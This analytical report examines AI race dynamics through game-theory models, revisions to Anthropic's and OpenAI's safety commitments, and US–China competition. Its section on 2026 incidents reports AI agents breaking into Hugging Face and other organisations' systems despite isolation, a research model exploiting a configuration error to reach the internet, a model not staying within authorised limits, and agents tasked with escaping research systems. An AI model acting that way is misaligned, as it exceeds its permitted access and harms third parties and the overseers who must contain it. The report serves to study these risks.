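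*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that only further development is dangerous. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, neither goes past the point where further development would be too risky even if the rival had stopped. Each can stop there because it knows the other will see this and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there can be an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

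Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and at high levels two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. More transparency can do harm at intermediate levels, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping itself. This can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, though even faster detection restores it.

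### Three laboratories and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, numerically models a race between three laboratories in which a catastrophe at one ruins all three. The race covers a dangerous period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety research, decides how much to use for making AI more capable, and serves customers with the rest. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower laboratory reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control AI at that level.

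When the laboratories race, they spend half their compute on capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%. The outcomes differ for two reasons. A laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, and each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, since the other two thirds fall on its rivals. The model can remove either factor and keep the other.

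| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize for speed, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, but each counts only a third | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize before laboratories count all the hazard they add closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after they do closes only 39%, and the average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters this much because the prize and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, so a laboratory that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to any reward for speed.

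None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the prize at whatever strength would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong commercial rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether it is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the prize explains 44% of the gap on average. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no prize fits the assumed speed, because impatience and the ignored hazard would already push the laboratories past it.

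The 69-month figure also depends on assuming that compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. It would then grow nearly 3,000-fold before the period ends, which is how the laboratories can finish with only 0.06% of it going into better models. Investors might not pay for so many chips if so few were used that way. If the delay is limited to twelve months, which is easier to imagine, the best common rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

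### One careful laboratory, or complete openness

A single laboratory that slows alone to the speed the common rule would set reduces the danger much less than the rule would. In Gan's main case, its two rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Most of this reduction comes from the careful laboratory lowering its own third of the hazard, and its rivals can still cause a catastrophe for everyone. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down wouldn't last, because at the slow speed each would gain by speeding up again.

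Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the reward for speed. In the model, if every laboratory must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the racing laboratories raise capability research to 75% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but lets the companies set their own speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

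Gan finds that complete openness would slow research as much as a common rule would. If each of three laboratories had to publish its findings about capability at once, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help any of them win the prize. Each discovery would also advance all three together, and they would share equally in its benefits and its danger. Each laboratory would then weigh danger against speed exactly as it would under a common rule. Sharing research usually speeds up progress, but here it would slow progress because the laboratories would lose most of their reason to do the research.

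Openness in practice is very different from openness in the theoretical model. Companies release their open-weight models after a delay and keep some of their research private, which restores part of the reward for being ahead. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the theoretical model doesn't account for. The only catastrophe it includes is a loss of control during development, so it omits the danger of criminals using what the laboratories publish.

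### The suicide region

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches the opposite conclusion about shared danger in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players can each launch an AGI. It is safe with probability π, in which case the first to launch wins a prize V and the second gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. Launching costs I. The expected payoffs are:

- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player who launches first
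- −(1 − π)D for the player who comes second

The loss from disaster is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a player compares them. Launching first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. With π = 0.5, V = 100, I = 10 and D = 1,000, the first player can expect −460 and the second −500. Both know that a launch will, on average, leave them far worse off than they are now, but each still prefers to launch first. Tan calls this the "suicide region".

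Tan correctly adds that the region grows as the disaster gets worse. It grows because more of the launches that would have happened anyway become bad for the player who makes them. A worse disaster doesn't make anyone launch who would otherwise have waited.

The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. If neither player launches, each gets 0, which is much better than −460. Tan omits this possibility because the paper is about a race already under way, in which a player's rival will launch if the player waits. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND Corporation study in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon examine the choice before a race begins and find that cooperation can be stable if the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. Nuclear deterrence also depends on what a country expects if it waits. A country that doesn't launch a nuclear attack can expect to survive,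 so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

Fudenberg and Koh's model contains the same trap. In the range where both racing and pacing are possible, a firm that is level with its rival and sure that the rival will never slow down has no reason to slow down. But their firms can watch each other and respond, so restraint by one can lead to restraint by the other, while Tan's players make a single, final decision. Tan's players also compete for a winner-take-all prize, whereas profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model depend on how far apart the firms are. If the second player in Tan's model received half the prize, launching first would bring no advantage.

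Tan also assumes that a launch is equally dangerous whoever makes it, and the result depends on this assumption. Suppose a player thinks its own launch has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60% chance. It can now expect −460 from launching and −400 from waiting, so it waits. With a difference of only ten percentage points, the size of the disaster affects the decision again.

The two models lead to different predictions about the effects of a serious but survivable AI accident that convinced everyone the danger was greater than they had thought. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the accident could make pacing possible where only racing had been sustainable, or make racing unsustainable. Tan expects such a warning to change little unless it leads governments to alter the payoffs, for example by making whoever launches an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit.

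### Companies and states

Companies fit Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions better than states do in most respects. Even an accident that kills none of a company's staff could end its profits, because governments could shut down the whole industry afterwards. Customers can switch between models, so a company can usually survive being second. Rivals can learn a good deal about one another from their released models. Companies also answer to governments that could impose a common speed, although Gan points out that cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust questions.

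Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, but at least five American developers and several Chinese ones are competing near the frontier, and the danger can grow with the number of competitors. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four.

The United States and China fit the models' assumption of two rivals, though Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think their results might apply to them. No authority above the two states can enforce a common speed, and a state can hide a military project better than a company can hide a product. Leaders who fear permanent subordination may see no value in coming second. The Lowy Institute commentary therefore places Washington and Beijing in the suicide region and predicts that they will ignore the danger as a normal part of competing.

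But Tan's result holds only if the rival will launch whatever happens, and the Chinese government's visible conduct so far doesn't suggest that it would. The kind of danger matters too. The United States and China both have reason to fear an AI that escapes human control, but a Chinese model that helped criminals attack American hospitals would do most of its harm in America, so Beijing has much less reason to slow down to prevent that.

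### When rivals disagree about the danger

All these calculations assume that the rivals agree on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose in the first example company A puts the hazard at 0.2 and company B puts it at 0.05. A would much rather pace. B thinks racing is worth 10 and pacing 6.7, so it races. If the two are level, A can't avoid the danger by slowing down, so it has to race as well. Fudenberg and Koh don't model such a disagreement, but their argument about low hazards still applies. Pacing fails if either side's estimate is below the lower cutoff, however worried the other side is.

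A rival who is sincerely optimistic about AI safety looks to a competitor just like the rival in *Racing to Ruin* who never stops. The competitor may also mistake a worried rival for an optimist, since both say in public that they intend to win. When Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, he gave Chinese officials a reason to expect no American restraint, whatever his colleagues privately believed.

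Rivals have more reason to hurry, however, if each thinks it is more careful than the other. In Tan's example, suppose each side thinks its own launch has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. Each can then expect −350 from launching first and −500 from coming second. The advantage of being first has grown from 40 to 150, and it grows further as the feared disaster gets worse, so those most afraid of a catastrophe would have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan reads statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk about why their companies must compete as examples of this reasoning, though they can't all be right about being safer than the others.

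Better evidence of the danger would help most if it convinced the least worried side. That side also has the most reason to be suspicious of the evidence, because a rival trying to gain time would issue the same warnings as one that was truly afraid. Beijing, for example, would have reason to doubt an American warning about losing control of AI, because the US government has spent four years restricting China's access to chips.

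## How AI companies' safety commitments have held under competition

If competition makes AI companies careless, their safety promises should weaken as rivals catch up. This can be checked because leading developers have published such promises since 2023 and revised them several times. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI is mixed. Both companies gave themselves more freedom to proceed when rivals do, but both also stopped some of their work in 2026 after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers.

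### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of promises by an AI company that if a model turns out to have certain dangerous abilities, the company will have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

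Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one of its thresholds at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic carried out a new full assessment if a first check found that a model was much stronger than the last one it had fully assessed, or that six months of refinements had accumulated since then.

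If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The model then needed safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that could stop criminals from stealing its parameters. Anthropic activated these stronger protections in May 2025.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. Models rated "High" need safeguards before release, and models rated "Critical" also need them during development. According to The Decoder, an internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. At both companies, some of the people who judge whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for its commercial success.

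### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its safety policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

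Anthropic's promise always had an exception for competitors, which the company later widened. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would also have to press the US government to regulate.

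Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the general promise to pause. It replaces it with promises that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | October 2024 to February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Implied pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
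| All competitors at the same level have strong safeguards | Implied pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | No promised delay |

The new promises to delay apply only to models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top research teams. For other models, Anthropic promises to maintain the protections it introduced in 2025 whatever its competitors do. It will also make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

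Competition probably does the most damage when a close rival is careless, and Anthropic now makes no promise to delay in that situation. Promises to match competitors are also weak, because if every company promised only to be as careful as the others, they could all keep their word by being equally careless. Anthropic's minimum protections limit how careless it could become, but they were designed for today's dangers.

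Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover. But a company can pause without a policy, and Anthropic's old promise to pause was valuable because breaking it would have been embarrassing.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

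Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Politicians had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, and Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

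The company also described a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Companies rarely say so plainly that rivalry has weakened one of their safety promises. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It changed its policy because of competition it expected, and the change doesn't show that it had released a model it considered too dangerous.

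The parts of the policy that Anthropic kept also fit the argument about competition. It kept the 2025 protections, which it had introduced at what it called reasonable cost. It turned more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing its models. If safety work slows a company down, competition would likely lead it to give up the most demanding promises first. However, a company without rivals might also have dropped promises that it didn't know how to keep.

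Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered burdensome measures or even a pause. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of what it will do. In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals. But it sets the goals and judges its own progress, and it must obtain an outside review of its reports only in certain cases. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, the power to request such reviews.

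Others think the change did more harm. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic let people think the promise was more binding than it was, and they worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. That would badly weaken the argument that careful companies should stay in the race to set an example.

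### Earlier changes at both companies

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had written that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

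The reasoning behind this clause is sensible, since a strict filter on one model prevents little additional harm if anyone can already download a similar model that helps with cyberattacks. But a developer that uses this argument judges itself against the least careful company in the industry. If five developers each decide that their own release adds little danger, the total increase may be large. Anthropic also uses this argument in some cases, but its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

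In the same revision, OpenAI made tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy voluntary, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had also greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews are what one would expect if competition weakens safety, but OpenAI was also automating more of its tests to keep up with frequent updates, and automated tests can be both faster and more thorough. Judging whether safety suffered would require knowing what the testers no longer had time to do.

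Anthropic's smaller changes are even harder to attribute to competition. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It then lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic keeps a history of these changes on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

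In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next danger level by the time it built models at the current one, saying the promise added unnecessary complexity. Two months later it released Claude 4 Opus, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the release might have broken the original promise. Some of the first rules were probably badly designed, since nobody had written such a policy before, but these changes also made it easier to release models on schedule.

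Rivalry has also helped spread safety frameworks. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. A company that wants to look responsible to customers, recruits and governments has a reason to match a competitor's published safeguards. This incentive probably works best for measures that outsiders can see and that don't delay products much.

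### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, a non-profit evaluator, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests since April. A company that thinks about safety only before a public release can easily miss such dangers, which arose during testing.

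Both companies then held back some of their work, though most of the pauses were short:

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | When or for how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models before deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run using reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and some higher-risk training | Halt disclosed on 31 August; the training pause lasted several weeks |
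| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September; still an example of a held-back model on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Initial training of new frontier models | Six weeks, reported by 1 December |

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI stopped this training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed both training and internal use on 1 October.

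OpenAI used those 11 days to let teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws. The company then repaired its systems and cut frontier training off from the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

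The pauses are evidence that competition does not always override safety commitments. OpenAI gave up training time while its rivals were free to continue, and it held back a finished product that, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Its new precautions also require extra computing power on a continuing basis. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the increase for monitoring at about 20%. If that applied to all of a company's work, the company would need six chips to do what five did before.

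OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company is pacing both development and release. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches the public, and it acknowledges that this slows releases.

But the pauses were too short to show how much a company would sacrifice. Most estimates put Chinese developers four to nine months behind, so eleven days is a small part of that lead, though it could matter more against an American rival. OpenAI also continued to release very capable models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The framework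 led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and limit the model's full cyber abilities to a small group, but the company still began rolling it out two days later.

### Attempts to slow down together

OpenAI later said that its pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories had similar standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). Several proposals to solve this problem appeared in 2026, including an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July and Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September.

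Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outside evaluators could make cheating easier to detect, but they don't slow development by themselves, and nobody had yet promised to adopt a common pace.

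Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. A few days after the essay appeared, ETV Bharat reported that he had implied the industry didn't need to slow down together, and had mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay is some evidence that companies will delay dangerous models on their own, which would make a common rule less necessary. But each company decides for itself when to end a delay, and its rivals may decide differently. In Gan's model, described earlier, restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule for all of them.

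On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Chinese developers didn't sign it. It may still be useful, because a board could find it harder to ignore a serious weakness once an auditor has found it.

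By 1 December both Altman and Amodei had gone further. Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common safety standards that would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI thinks society should decide how far that is, and the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew. Before crossing a limit, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argued that common standards would prevent the more careful companies from falling behind, but it did not specify who would enforce them.

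OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. A single number would make a limit easy to state, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Since recent progress has come increasingly from work done after a model's initial training, a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

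### Whether restraint protects the leading companies

Critics have accused the leading companies of using safety to control the market, according to a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The suspicion is reasonable. Suppose audits and safety reviews cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $40 billion, but two-thirds for a start-up earning $30 million. OpenAI also wants international discussions on standards to cover both open-weight and closed models. Open-weight models are cheap competitors to its own products, and a standard that required developers to monitor users or withdraw faulty models could shut them out.

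A rule can be good even if companies support it for commercial reasons, so it helps to look at whom each rule would restrain. A rule that costs every developer the same amount favours large companies. A limit on capability restrains the leaders first, because companies further behind can keep improving until they reach it. The leaders would lose some of their advantage, so the limit is harder to see as a way of protecting them. But if only companies with expensive safety departments could get permission to exceed it, established companies would benefit again.

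Regulators could reduce this problem by exempting small developers whose models are far from dangerous. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. An exemption like this wouldn't help a small company that built a very dangerous model, but such a company has a weak case for one anyway. The objection is a good reason to keep the leading companies from writing common rules alone, rather than to have no common rules.

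### What caused the changes

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause came five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in can't have caused it. Competition is a likely cause because the company named it, though it also mentioned weak regulation and unclear tests. The incidents clearly did trigger OpenAI's pause in September, which began the day its model reached the internet. Competition may have kept that pause to 11 days, but the repairs may have taken only that long.

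The companies had legal reasons for caution too. In September a US senator opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. California and the European Union have begun to turn parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties, and OpenAI has published a separate document explaining how it meets them. Such laws could make companies keep their promises, but could also lead them to promise less. The second effect is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's February revision, because Anthropic also uses a separate document to meet its legal duties.

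OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have made it more or less willing to pause. Investors might punish a company for delaying its best product, but they might also avoid one whose agents could cause expensive damage to third parties. The pause is therefore consistent with both sincere concern about safety and a wish to reassure investors.

Better records of testing would help separate these causes. If companies published when testers received each model and when it went on sale, researchers could see whether testing got shorter when a rival was about to release a similar model. They would have to compare models of similar capability, because a minor update needs less testing than a new frontier model. If testing time fell just as much when no rival was close, automation or experience would be a better explanation than competition.

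Companies that had no public incident would also be a useful comparison. If they slowed down after July as well, fear of the shared danger or of new laws probably spread beyond the companies involved. If only OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, embarrassment and the need for repairs would explain more of the slowdown. Meta's delay of Muse suggests a wider effect, but Meta might have delayed the model anyway.

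Anthropic's six-week delay could be the most informative case. The company says it made the decision independently of any safety incidents. If its records showed that it was waiting for safety research to catch up while its chips were ready and a rival was moving ahead, the delay would be stronger evidence of voluntary restraint than any of the pauses that followed a break-in. If it was waiting for chips or data, the delay would not be evidence either way about its commitment to safety.

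## Whether one country's lead makes AI safer

A developer with no close rival could pause for much longer than OpenAI's eleven days in September 2026 without being overtaken. Many people who worry about AI safety therefore want the United States to stay well ahead of China, and many who worry little about safety want the same.

The argument that a US lead makes AI safer has four premises. The first is that someone will build very powerful AI, whatever the United States does. The second is that a rival such as China would use it worse or build it less carefully. The third is that the United States can win a lead and keep it. The fourth is that the United States will use part of that lead for safety, by taking more time over dangerous steps than it could if China were equally advanced. A country may want a lead for other reasons, but the safety argument needs something close to all four premises.

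### Ordinary and decisive leads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to allow "complete world domination". An ordinary lead is much weaker. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman say superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. Military capability would have to jump so suddenly that rivals couldn't keep up, and the system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Some analysts think AI could defeat deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines or building a missile defence that stops every warhead. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

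The size of the lead matters too. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

The argument that one country's lead makes AI safer requires only an ordinary lead, which would give that country time to slow down and work on safety. But if a rival might gain a decisive advantage, coming second is much worse, so the leader has less reason to risk its lead by slowing down.

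### The case for leading

Leopold Aschenbrenner treated safety and military strength as a single problem in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay. He expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage and thought the danger would be greatest if democracies and dictatorships raced neck and neck. He argued that a "healthy lead" for the democracies would leave a margin for error.

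Dario Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips and also to slow frontier AI development. When DeepSeek came close to matching American models at lower cost in January 2025, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made the controls even more important. In September 2026 he called for pacing frontier development. The two policies complement each other because the controls hold China back, which gives the leading developers time to move more slowly.

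Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case that an American lead would make AI safer. It argues that if the United States and China were level, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to skip prudent testing, and governments might be afraid to regulate. It also argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, China's use of foreign data centres and the distillation of American models.

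Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent puts more weight on defence. On 20 November 2026 he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A lead can help if defenders get the stronger model first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But this protection lasts only if users install the fixes before attackers have a similar model.

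### The Chinese reply

The Chinese government objects that technology restrictions obstruct cooperation. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed technological monopolies and barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. In May 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two countries should work together on developing and governing AI. The Chinese news site 观察者网 quoted him in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), which also reported Bessent's opposite view, that Beijing is willing to talk about AI because the United States is ahead.

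Recent events don't show whether one country's lead makes AI safer. Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, and within days Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The restrictions evidently didn't prevent that agreement, but it required little of either side. Beijing would find it much harder to accept an agreement to stop at current levels of capability, because that would make the American lead permanent, and its objection would grow stronger as the lead widened.

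### Whether someone else would build it anyway

Bessent said in September, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Some supporters of export controls dislike this reasoning. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi agrees with Amodei about the controls but objects to Amodei's adversarial framing and his flat statement that others will go ahead regardless.

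It is easier to believe that someone will eventually build very powerful AI than that China would build it during an American pause of a year or two. Chinese developers want to build AGI, but they are short of chips, and their government shows no clear sign of racing to build it.

The two papers against racing disagree about how much the rival's intentions matter. *Against Racing to AGI* gives each country a score of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it also gets 3, because its lead might not let it dominate, and the other gets 0. With these scores, racing is better for a country if its rival races and no worse if its rival holds back. The case for restraint therefore depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

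Suppose China would race with 90% probability if the United States did. Racing would then give the United States an expected score of 3 − 2 × 0.9 = 1.2. Holding back would give it an expected score of 3 × (1 − q), where q is the chance that China would race anyway. Restraint is therefore better only if it lowers the chance of China racing from 90% to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put little weight on the exact scores, and they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

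Katzke and Futerman think restraint is much easier. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine.

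The results differ mainly because the papers assign different values to winning alone. *Against Racing to AGI* scores it as highly as mutual restraint, whereas *The Manhattan Trap* gives it only a fifth of the value of mutual restraint, because Katzke and Futerman expect even the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. Someone who thinks an American victory would be better than mutual restraint would reject both sets of scores and conclude that the United States should race.

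### Whether a rival would be worse

Anthropic has two kinds of evidence that Chinese AI would be worse, the first of which is about how the state would use it. In Xinjiang, security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Better AI could replace many of the human enforcers repression has always depended on. This is a strong reason not to want the Chinese government to dominate the world, but a weaker reason to want a lead of a few months. China can run a surveillance system on last year's models, so an American lead of that length would only delay better tools for repression.

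The second question is how carefully Chinese companies build AI. By 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around refusals, compared with 8% for American models. These results are good evidence of weaker protection against misuse, though they come from a rival company and a rival government. They provide little evidence about whether Chinese or American companies are more likely to lose control of an AI system. The best-known failure of that kind in 2026 happened at OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, but American companies run more capable agents and may disclose more of what goes wrong.

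In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. It considers loss of control and a decisive Chinese advantage equally bad, so it takes the lower risk and builds.

The choice can change if Chinese domination is bad but not as bad as losing control. Suppose China would have a 10% chance of losing control. The United States should then wait if it considers Chinese domination less than about 44% as bad as losing control. If China's chance were 50%, the United States would do at least as well by building, however mild Chinese rule was. Both results hold only if an American superintelligence would remove the danger of a Chinese one, which would take a decisive advantage.

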